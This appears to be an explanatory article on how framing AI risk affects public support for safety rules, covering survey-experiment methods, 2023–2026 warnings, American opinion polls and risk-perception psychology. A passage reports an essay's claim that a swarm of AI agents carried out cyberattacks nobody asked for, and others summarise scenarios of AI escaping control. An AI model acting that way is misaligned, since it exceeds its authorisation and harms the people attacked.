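# How the Way AI Risk Is Described Affects Public Support for Safety Rules

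## What a frame is and how its effect is measured

Framing AI risk means choosing what to emphasise when telling people that artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous. Some scientists and campaigners emphasise existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Others emphasise present-day harms such as job loss, biased decisions, misinformation and danger to children. Speakers can choose whether to attach a year to the warning and whether to sound desperate or hopeful. The effect may also depend on whether the speaker is a professor, a campaigner or the head of a company that builds AI.

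Many of these speakers want governments to adopt safety rules, meaning binding requirements that AI developers test their systems, meet independent standards, report incidents, or slow or pause development. They disagree about which description of AI risk will win public support for such rules. That is a factual question about audiences, and social scientists have a method for studying it, but they can use it to answer only a narrower question than advocates usually ask.

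### Frames

In *Framing*, Entman (1993) wrote that to frame a subject is to pick out some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, so as to favour a particular reading. He said a frame can define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass moral judgement and suggest a remedy. His example was American news coverage of the cold war. Reporters treated a foreign civil war as the problem and communist rebels as the cause, condemned the rebels as atheist aggressors, and presented American support for the other side as the remedy. Not every frame does all four. For example, a campaigner who warns that companies are racing to build a machine nobody can control names a problem and a cause but doesn't suggest a remedy.

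Entman's main illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The first would save 200 for certain. The second had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Both save 200 on average. When the programmes were described this way, 72% chose the certain option. They then described the same programmes in terms of deaths: 400 die for certain, or there is a one-in-three chance that nobody dies. Only 22% chose the certain option.

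The two descriptions of the disease programmes are logically the same, so the wording alone caused the difference in responses. Most frames of AI risk also change the content. A message about extinction, for example, gives the audience different facts to think about than one about job loss. A closer parallel is a finding by Sniderman, Brody and Tetlock, which Entman also cites. Most people supported the rights of people with AIDS when a survey question stressed civil liberties, but most supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Such an effect might come from a shift of attention or from new information, and comparing two messages cannot show which.

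A framing effect is the change in a belief or preference that one description causes, compared with another description or with none. Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not show that the frame influenced anyone. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research three decades later and similarly concluded that framing is powerful, but people can always reframe an issue for themselves.

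### From message to action

"This message works" can mean three things. The message may change risk perception, meaning how likely and how serious people judge a danger to be. It may change what people want governments to do about AI. Or it may change behaviour, such as how people vote, whether they write to a representative, or whether they join a march. Advocates often claim that a message changes behaviour when they have shown only that it changes risk perception.

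A message about AI risk can lead to political action by changing people's beliefs, then their policy preferences, then the priority they give the issue, but it can fail at any of these steps. Suppose a voter comes across a video of a scientist warning that AI could escape human control. The video won't change her beliefs if she scrolls past it, suspects the scientist of advertising the product, or already believes the warning. Even if she accepts the danger, she may oppose a slowdown because she expects a rival country to continue anyway. Or she may favour a slowdown but care far more about her rent. Researchers use the term "salience" for how highly people rank an issue among those that matter to them politically.

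A message can lose some of its effect at each step from perceived danger to support for a rule to voting, and these losses multiply. In a hypothetical example, a message convinces 10 viewers in 100 that AI is more dangerous than they had thought. Four of those ten come to support a rule they had opposed, and one of the four takes it into account when voting. A ten-point effect on perceived danger has become a one-point effect on voting. A message that offers a concrete remedy might also win support for it among people whose sense of danger has not changed, so a researcher who measured only fear would miss the effect.

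The best evidence for keeping the three claims apart is Amsalem and Zoizner's *Real, but Limited* (2022), a meta-analysis of 138 experiments on political framing. On average, frames had medium-sized effects on political attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour.

### How a survey experiment works

A survey experiment randomly assigns respondents to see different messages, so that the researcher can attribute differences in their answers to the messages. To test whether a warning about extinction raises support for mandatory safety testing, for example, a researcher first recruits a sample, ideally one that resembles the whole population. A computer then randomly assigns each person to one of two groups. Druckman and colleagues, in *Experiments*, define random assignment as giving everyone an equal chance of being in a particular condition. The treated group reads the warning,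 while the control group reads either nothing or a passage of similar length on a neutral subject. Everyone then answers the same question.

Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, party, education, existing worry about AI, and traits that nobody measured. If more of the treated group then support testing, the cause is either the warning or chance.

The meaning of the result depends on the control group. If the control group reads no message, the researcher can tell whether the warning has any effect. If it reads a second warning, such as one about job loss, she can only compare the two warnings' effects, and it's possible that neither has any.

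A yes-or-no question gives a result in percentage points. Many researchers prefer a 1-to-7 agreement scale, which picks up smaller changes in opinion. They then report the effect in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely answers spread, so they can compare studies that used different scales. By convention, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is small and 0.5 is medium.

Careful researchers also preregister a study before collecting any answers, by filing a public, dated plan that fixes the hypotheses, outcomes, sample size and analysis. Without a plan, they could measure twenty outcomes and report only those that appeared to change. Even if the message affected none of them, about one in twenty would pass the usual test for statistical significance by chance.

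Now an invented result. In the control group 300 of 500 people (60%) support mandatory testing, and in the treated group 330 of 500 (66%) do, so the estimated effect is 6 points. Another 1,000 people would have given a slightly different answer, and the standard error measures how different:

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 500 + 0.66 × 0.34 / 500) ≈ 0.0305, or about 3.05 points.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of 5.97 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 11.97 points. If a researcher repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. A result is called statistically significant when its interval excludes zero, as this one barely does.

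The result is still weak. If one fewer person in the treated group had supported testing, the interval would have included zero. If the true effect is exactly 6 points, an identical repeat has only about an even chance of reaching significance. The effect is about 0.12 standard deviations, which is small by convention, although a 6-point shift would decide many referendums. Detecting smaller effects takes many more people. Each group needs about 2,000 for the interval around an observed 3-point difference to exclude zero.

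Readers often mistake an interval that includes zero for proof that a message does nothing. An estimate of 2 points with a margin of 6 is compatible with anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8. An interval wholly below zero would be evidence of backlash, meaning that opinion moved against the message's aim. Another common mistake is to rank messages by which ones reached significance. Suppose a second message, shown to another 500 people, brought support to 64%. Its 4-point effect would not be significant and the first message's 6-point effect would be, but the gap between them is only 2 points, with a margin of about 6, so those data could not show which message was better.

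### Ceilings, fading and single polls

If 90% of the control group already supports a rule, no message can add more than ten percentage points. This ceiling effect can make a persuasive message look ineffective. It is a particular problem in research on AI, because large majorities tell pollsters that they favour some kind of regulation. Researchers can avoid it by asking about more demanding policies, such as a pause that would cost respondents money.

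Most survey experiments measure the outcome minutes after the message. To learn whether the change lasts, researchers have to question the same people again days or weeks later. Few do, and they have often found that the effect had faded. However, a single exposure is a poor model of a real campaign, which repeats its message for months.

Real campaigns also have opponents, and Amsalem and Zoizner found only small effects in the more realistic studies, where respondents saw competing frames. For *Reality Bites* (2015), Bechtel and colleagues ran their experiment during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration. Voters responded to frames and party cues by falling back on their existing party loyalties, whichever side the message favored. A 2023 experiment on AI messages may therefore overstate the effect the same words would have now, because the issue was newer and less partisan then.

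A single poll cannot show cause and effect. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, a blog essay (SmarterArticles, 2026), asserted that a week of alarming statements by AI insiders in September 2026 "did move the numbers". Its evidence was one poll from just after that week, in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity. The essay's earlier figure, from October 2025, was 53%, but it came from a different pollster that had asked how likely that outcome was. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a person can see "a moderate risk" of something without calling it "somewhat likely".

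Asking identical questions before and after the warnings would have been better but still not enough, because politicians' arguments about AI that week could also have changed people's answers. Comparing people who saw the warnings with people who did not would not help either, because those who follow AI news may have been more worried to begin with. Randomly assigning who sees the warnings removes both problems.

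### The best-known warnings, 2023 to 2026

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released a one-sentence warning calling for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The sentence defines a problem and ranks it, but includes no cause, culprit, date or rule, which is presumably why such different people could sign. In the press release, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, also mentioned misinformation and other immediate risks, which the sentence leaves out.

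Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) made the scenario in *AI 2027* as detailed as they could. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it engaging. Published on 3 April 2025, the scenario follows an invented company, OpenBrain, as it uses AI to speed up its own AI research, and it has two endings, a "race" and a more hopeful "slowdown". The authors said they were aiming for predictive accuracy and were not recommending anything. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

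The title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book published in September 2025, states a cause and an outcome and implies a remedy. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that a sufficiently smart AI would develop goals of its own that conflict with ours, and that humans would lose the conflict. The book became a New York Times bestseller. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about such systems. MIRI's announcement, *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025), lists getting everyone talking as one of the book's main goals, in the hope that wider understanding would lead to serious action.

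Alexander reviewed the book on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and described a disagreement among people worried about AI risk. Incrementalists think a moderate tone keeps universities, companies and governments listening. MIRI thinks the public is sick of hedged language and might rise up if someone made the case plainly. Alexander observed that each camp sincerely holds its position and also thinks its own tone persuades better. They cannot both be right about the same audience, and an experiment that randomly assigned people to read one tone or the other could test their claims.

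The warnings of 2026 came largely from inside the AI companies. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned and wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). AI companies have described their own technology as a threat before, and sceptics have seen this as a way to make the products seem all-powerful. Coxon said his fears were not a "marketing stunt".

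Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

Four days after Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay in a quite different tone. It began with the diseases AI might cure and Amodei's own early-stage cancer before turning to the danger. He argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He insisted that pacing did not mean halting, and proposed outside evaluators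 working inside each company, then coordination among democracies, then a global effort.

Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse but objected that the argument came from someone whose company was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence outright. President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction and was soon calling the fear a hoax.

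## What the public believes and which rules it supports

By the autumn of 2026, most Americans thought AI was dangerous and wanted the government to do more about it. Campaigners who describe AI risk therefore have an audience that already agrees with much of their message. How many people agree depends heavily on what pollsters ask, and their questions have varied widely.

### Opinion in the autumn of 2026

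The most detailed answers come from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026. Quinnipiac's interviewers, who dial random phone numbers across the country, asked adults how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". 73% were concerned (38% very, 35% somewhat), and 25% were not.

Support for rules was higher still, with 91% saying it was very or somewhat important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. Eighty-six percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, and 9% opposed it. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that 81% in the same poll put safety above staying at the forefront of AI innovation, while 14% put innovation first.

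When Quinnipiac offered four positions on the pace of AI development, 47% of respondents chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll report from 18 September, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. Most of the CBS respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. But when Quinnipiac's respondents had to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so autonomously.

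The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, published another poll in October. In it, 64% of respondents said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half rated promoting innovation that highly, and slightly fewer did so for competition with China.

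Many people who are optimistic about AI still want more regulation. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) describes a February and March survey of 1,330 adult citizens, 65% of whom thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. This view was held by 83% of those who expected AI's impact on the country to be very negative and 43% of those who expected it to be very positive. A campaigner could therefore win over many optimists without first frightening them.

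Many Americans also expect both good and bad results from AI. In the Annenberg survey, 57% expected AI to help medical research and 16% expected harm. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. Those shares add up to 121.2%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both.

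### How the question changes the answer

The share of Americans who fear that AI will end humanity ranges from about a quarter to about three quarters, depending on the poll. The lowest figure comes from a poll by The Argument, an American magazine, in which 27% of registered voters thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Public First, a London polling firm, surveyed adults online for Politico a few days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. It found that 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one (The Express Tribune, 2026, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*). Another 22% saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). The online pollster YouGov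 asked about "a technology" without naming AI.

| Poll | Respondents | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, reported by Jain | 3,008 registered voters, 29 May–3 June 2026 | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% likely |
| YouGov | Americans | How concerned they are that a technology will end the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| Politico, reported by The Express Tribune | 2,064 adults, 13–15 September 2026 | How great the risk is that advanced AI destroys humanity | 63% at least moderate |
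| Quinnipiac University Poll | Adults, published 30 September 2026 | How concerned they are that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

Someone can be concerned about extinction, or call it a moderate risk, without thinking it likely. A woman who puts the chance at one in ten, for example, wouldn't call it likely, but she might well call it a moderate risk and would certainly be concerned. She would count towards the 63% and the 73% but not the 27%. The same public could therefore give all of these answers in the same week without anyone changing their mind.

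Quinnipiac's wording also sets the lowest bar of the four, because a system can threaten human survival without ending it, and "could potentially" lowers the bar further. Headlines lower it again by combining people who are "somewhat" concerned with those who are "very" concerned. The shares giving the strongest answers are much closer together. In Politico's poll 37% called the risk significant or almost certain, and in Quinnipiac's 38% were very concerned. Some of the remaining gap between these figures and the 27% in Jain's poll may reflect a real change in opinion, because Jain's poll came before the September warnings and the other two came after.

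The answer format also affects how much concern a poll finds. In March 2026 Quinnipiac asked 1,397 adults how concerned they were about AI, and 80% said very or somewhat. About ten days later, YouGov (2026) showed 1,099 adult citizens a list of feelings about AI and let them tick as many as they liked. Only 47% ticked "concerned", while 54% ticked "cautious". Some people who ticked "cautious" but not "concerned" would presumably have told a Quinnipiac interviewer that they were somewhat concerned.

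Poll results vary less on jobs than on extinction, with a range of 13 points compared with 46. In March, 70% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, and in June, 71% of the Pew Research Center's expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years. In the summer, 58% of Annenberg's respondents said AI's effect on employment would be negative, but that poll also offered a middle answer, "equal", which 23% chose. One plausible reason for the narrower range is that "fewer jobs" means roughly the same thing to everyone, while people have to decide for themselves what counts as a risk to humanity.

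Support for a pause depends on wording as much as fear of extinction does. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% wanted to stop building powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. In Politico's, 48% agreed that AI was "good enough" and that companies should pause, while 31% wanted them to continue. Support was highest in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. Just under two-thirds of them supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe.

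Quinnipiac's list included slowing down, so people who wanted something short of a full stop could choose it. Politico's poll let them choose only pausing, continuing or giving no view. The Future of Life Institute's survey has the highest figure but is the oldest of the three, from autumn 2025, so growing alarm cannot explain the difference. The Institute's and Quinnipiac's figures may reflect the same public opinion, even though campaigners could quote the first to show that Americans want a pause and opponents could quote the second to show that they don't.

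### Before and after the warnings of September 2026

Coxon's posts and Dario Amodei's essay on slowing AI development reached a huge audience within a few days in September 2026. This was something like a natural experiment, in which an event outside researchers' control changes what people are exposed to. Researchers can use it only if a pollster asked a question in the same words before and after.

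Quinnipiac asked respondents whether AI will do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 55% expected more harm and 34% more good in the 19–23 March poll. In September, after the warnings, the figures were 53% and 34%.

A fall of two points could easily be due to chance. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September margin was similar, the margin for the difference is √(3.3² + 3.3²), or about 4.7 points. The true change therefore lies between a fall of about 7 points and a rise of about 3. These polls are evidence against a large rise in the share of Americans who expect AI to harm them, but they don't rule out a small one.

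They are even weaker evidence of what the warnings did on their own, since much else happened in those six months and there is no control group of Americans who did not hear the September warnings. The question may also be the wrong one, because someone whom Coxon persuaded that AI could kill everyone within ten years might still expect a chatbot to make her working day easier.

The questions that better match the warnings have no earlier results for comparison. Quinnipiac reported no question about human survival in March, and Politico's poll has no earlier version with the same wording. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in the week of the warnings, which might reflect a difference between the two countries or between the questions.

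Similar questions from different pollsters don't clearly fill the gap, because their answer options differ. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% chose "too quickly" in February, close to the 64% who chose "too fast" in the Associated Press poll in October. But Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. Among those who gave an opinion, 75% of Pew's respondents thought AI was moving too quickly, against 65% in the October poll. The share who think so may have fallen between the two polls, or Pew's unsure respondents may be people who would otherwise have picked "about right".

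Similar questions can get different answers even when the same pollster asks them. On 9–11 May, 71% of respondents told YouGov that AI was advancing too fast. When YouGov (2026) asked a similar question three weeks later, 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents said so, which means the national figure must have been below 71%. Nothing comparable to Coxon's resignation happened between the two polls.

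Opinion does move over longer periods, but mostly at other times. In the trend tables from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 44% in April 2025 and had risen to 55% before March 2026, while the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. Gallup (2026) found that the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good also rose 11 points, from 36% in 2025 to 47% in 2026.

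Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned, changing the wording slightly after the first year. The share who were more concerned was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, then rose to 52% by the summer of 2023. It has stayed within two points of that in every survey since, most recently 52% in June 2026.

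The one big jump came in the months when ChatGPT spread and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, so Pew's surveys cannot separate the effect of the product from the effect of the warning. This measure did not visibly change after *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in 2025. Concern may still have changed in strength or subject. The share of Pew's respondents who expected fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, and Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that the share who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

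Questioning the same people twice is a better way to measure change. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, 1,241 of whom had also answered in February and March. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65.4% to 67.9%. The 95% confidence interval for that change runs from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 7.2, so the increase could be due to chance. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 48.9% to 60.6%, and the confidence interval for that rise, 6.9 to 16.6 points, is well above zero.

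Among only the people who answered both times, Annenberg estimated that the share saying there is "too little" regulation rose by 3.4 points, with an interval from −0.3 to 7.1. This interval is narrower because comparing each person with their own earlier answer removes much of the noise from drawing different samples. Surveying the panel in late August and again in late September would have been far more informative than any of the comparisons above, though it would still have lacked a control group.

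The data centre result also shows that American opinion on an AI question can shift by more than ten points in four months. Opinion on whether AI would be good or bad for the country barely moved over the same period, with 42% expecting a negative impact in the first round and 40% in the second.

### What people choose between concrete rules

Most polls ask about one rule at a time, so people can support all of them without having to choose between them. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, made people choose between packages in a conjoint experiment. A computer varied the features of each package at random, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature mattered. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people, with at least 2,000 in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

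Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI: three about the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. A short text before each set described both benefits and risks. The proposals differed in up to three ways:

- The purpose was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the regulation.
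- It would apply at either the national or the international level.

Respondents chose one proposal from each pair and then rated both on a scale from 1 to 7.

Proposals for safety won roughly 56% of the time and proposals for innovation roughly 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. If the choice between safety and innovation had made no difference, each would have won half the time. People also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but those gaps were about a quarter as large.

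The 12-point gap understates how often safety proposals beat innovation proposals, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose. In those pairs safety proposals win exactly half the time, since one of the two always wins and the other loses. For safety proposals to win 56% overall, they must have won about 60% of the pairs in which safety competed with innovation (0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × 60.5% ≈ 56%).

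That is a clear preference, but much weaker than Quinnipiac's 81% to 14%. Some of the difference comes from the method. The seven countries include India, where the preference for safety was modest, and China, where it was too small to be statistically significant. Lundgren and Tallberg also kept people who failed an attention check in their main analysis, and random answers pull the result towards 50%. But some of the difference probably arises because any priority loses support when people have to weigh it against others. A respondent who puts safety first in the abstract may still pick an innovation proposal because she likes who would write it.

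Countries differed more on who should make the rules. Respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred governments. Brazilians slightly preferred technology firms, and Indians and South Africans had no significant preference. Respondents in five countries favoured international rules, but those in the two leading AI powers did not. The Chinese preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. Campaigners for an AI treaty in the United States therefore can't assume that Americans who support safety rules will also support international ones.

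Even the less popular options got average ratings above the midpoint of the scale. People in all seven countries seem to want AI regulation of almost any kind, with weaker preferences about which kind. Respondents who saw AI as riskier also preferred safety over innovation more strongly. Lundgren and Tallberg randomized the features of the proposals but not people's beliefs about risk, so this correlation doesn't show that a message that made AI seem riskier would also strengthen the preference for safety.

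American polls that offer a middle option agree with the CBS and Quinnipiac results on slowing down. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June, found that voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards both to no regulation and to a ban. The institute campaigns for such standards and chose the questions. Rutgers, which does not campaign for them, offered a simpler choice and found a smaller majority, with 59% wanting strict regulation because of AI's potential risks and 25% wanting minimal regulation to promote innovation.

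### How much room is left for persuasion

Because 86% of people already support independent safety standards, a message could raise support by at most 14 points, and 9 of those points would have to come from people who oppose the standards. Strength of feeling also has little room to grow, since 74% already think guardrails are very important.

Support is also harder to raise when it is already high. Suppose a message raises support for a rule from 50% to 56%. The odds of support, meaning the number of supporters for each non-supporter, rise from 1 to about 1.27. If the message raises the odds by the same proportion for other rules, it lifts support for Quinnipiac's option of stopping from 30% to 35% and for Politico's pause from 48% to 54%, but support for independent standards from 86% to only about 89%. In a survey experiment with 500 people in each group, the margin of error around that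 3-point difference would be about 4 points, so the researcher would probably report no significant effect even though the message worked.

Support for independent standards may also be less firm than 86% suggests. The only drawback in Quinnipiac's question was slower development, which most Americans would welcome. Nobody knows how much of the 86% support would last through a campaign warning of higher prices or of losing a race to China. A message that preserved that support would be valuable, even though a single survey would show no increase from it.

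Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their top two issues, so there is far more room to change how much people care about it.

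## How people judge unfamiliar dangers

An insurer can calculate the risk of house fires by multiplying how often they happen by how much damage they do. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), a study of attitudes in Germany and China, notes that this calculation becomes difficult when the probabilities or consequences are hard to model, as with AI. The public has to judge AI some other way. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people judge nuclear power, pesticides and many other hazards. From one of their findings, campaigners can predict that people will want the strictest rules for the dangers they dread most.

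### Dread and the unknown

Earlier researchers had tried to infer how much risk society accepts from the risks it already put up with. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked people directly. Their participants were members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, in Oregon, and their husbands. Each judged 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power, in three steps:

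- Some participants rated how risky each item was to society, giving the safest a 10 and an item twice as risky a 20. Others rated benefits in the same way.
- Everyone then said whether each item was too risky, acceptable as it was, or could be riskier, and by what factor.
- Finally, everyone rated each item from 1 to 7 on nine qualities. These included whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can avoid harm by their own skill, whether the risk is new, whether scientists understand it, and whether it kills people one at a time or many at once.

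Averaging the answers to the last step gives a table with 30 rows and nine columns. Many columns rise and fall together. For example, people tend to think scientists don't understand the hazards they rate as new. Factor analysis is a statistical technique that replaces such columns with a few underlying scores, called factors. Two factors accounted for 80% of the variation in the 1978 table.

Slovic (1987), in *Perception of risk*, described two factors in how people judge hazards, now known as dread risk and unknown risk. A hazard scores high on dread risk when it feels uncontrollable, could kill many people at once, is likely to be fatal and provokes a gut reaction. It scores high on unknown risk when it is new, its harm is delayed or hard to observe, and neither scientists nor the people exposed understand it. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* reports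 that researchers have repeatedly found a third factor, the number of people exposed. Slovic reported that dread risk mattered most. The higher a hazard scored on it, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted it regulated.

This way of explaining perceived risk, by having people rate many hazards on many qualities, is the psychometric paradigm.

### Placing AI on the two factors

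To illustrate the method, suppose people rate six hazards from 1 to 7 on four qualities. Two of the hazards are descriptions of AI. The table gives invented average ratings.

| Hazard | Harms many at once | Beyond personal control | New | Poorly understood | Dread score | Unknown score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Flying | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Food colouring | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
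| Nuclear power | 7 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| AI described as job loss | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3.5 | 5 |
| AI described as extinction | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6.5 | 7 |

A correlation measures how closely two columns move together, from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (exactly together). "Harms many at once" and "beyond personal control" correlate at 0.96, and "new" and "poorly understood" at 0.89. Any column from the first pair correlates with any from the second at only 0.09 to 0.28. The four columns therefore hold little more than two pieces of information, and averaging each pair gives a dread score and an unknown score. (A real factor analysis would weight every column instead of simply averaging two.)

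AI described as job loss and AI described as extinction both score high on the unknown. They differ by three points on dread, where AI described as job loss scores closer to food colouring than to AI described as extinction. If Slovic's pattern holds, people who hear about extinction should want stricter rules.

The invented ratings favour that conclusion, though. Several of the original scales concern death, which job loss rarely involves, but a driver who expects a machine to take her job may still feel a lot of dread.

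### How well the pattern has held up

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study in August 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online. These participants put the 30 hazards in almost the same order of riskiness as the Oregon group had, and the nine qualities again reduced to two factors. But the hazards they thought riskiest were no longer clearly the ones they most wanted made safer. In 1978 the correlations between perceived risk and the desire for more safety were 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups of participants. In 2013 they were 0.19 and 0.25, too weak to distinguish from zero with only 30 hazards.

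Handguns had the highest risk rating, yet on average people wanted them hardly any safer. People rated motor vehicles as much less risky but wanted them five to eight times safer. The averaging method may explain part of the handgun result. Fox-Glassman and Weber used a geometric mean, in which one person who wants a hazard ten times safer cancels out another who would accept it ten times riskier, so a public sharply divided over guns could produce an average close to no change.

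Fox-Glassman and Weber also found that hazards seemed riskier when people dreaded them more and less risky when people understood them less. The two effects were about equal in size. This suggests that campaigners who stress how strange and unprecedented AI is could make it seem less risky. However, the finding may not apply to AI, because the study's list of hazards included nothing newer than the 1970s, and the least understood items were things like food colouring.

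*Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024), a much larger study, also casts doubt on the importance of the unknown. In it, 2,360 people rated 1,004 risks, including AI, on the nine qualities, and another 1,506 people rated how risky each one was. A single dimension resembling dread dominated, and it correlated with riskiness at 0.82. Newness was at least as closely related to this dimension as to the next one. If that is right, the difference in dread between the two descriptions of AI matters much more than the difference in novelty. The ratings date from before ChatGPT's release, when most people had only read about AI.

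### What Germans thought AI might do

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, applied the method to AI. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do in the next decade and had 1,100 German adults each rate 15 of them for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value, on scales from −100% to +100%.

The average risk score was +35%. The statements rated riskiest were that criminals would misuse AI (+68%), that it would supervise our private lives (+67%) and that it would determine warfare (+66%). The statement that AI would see humans as a threat was not among the top three. People saw the least risk in AI being funny (−23%).

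People's estimates of how likely a development was had no significant relation to their ratings of its risk. They may have been rating how bad it would be if it happened. A campaigner who convinces an audience that a harm is coming soon does not necessarily make it seem more dangerous.

People gave lower benefit ratings to statements they rated as riskier, with a correlation of −0.52. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes the same pattern for technologies such as nuclear energy and genetically modified food. One might expect actual risks and benefits to rise together, since a dangerous technology usually survives only if it is useful. Slovic and others explain the pattern by the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge both the risk and the benefit of something from their overall good or bad feeling about it.

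The replication of the 1978 study indirectly supports this explanation, because a feeling can link two judgements only if the same person makes both. In the replication, one group rated risk and a different group rated benefit, and the two sets of ratings were unrelated.

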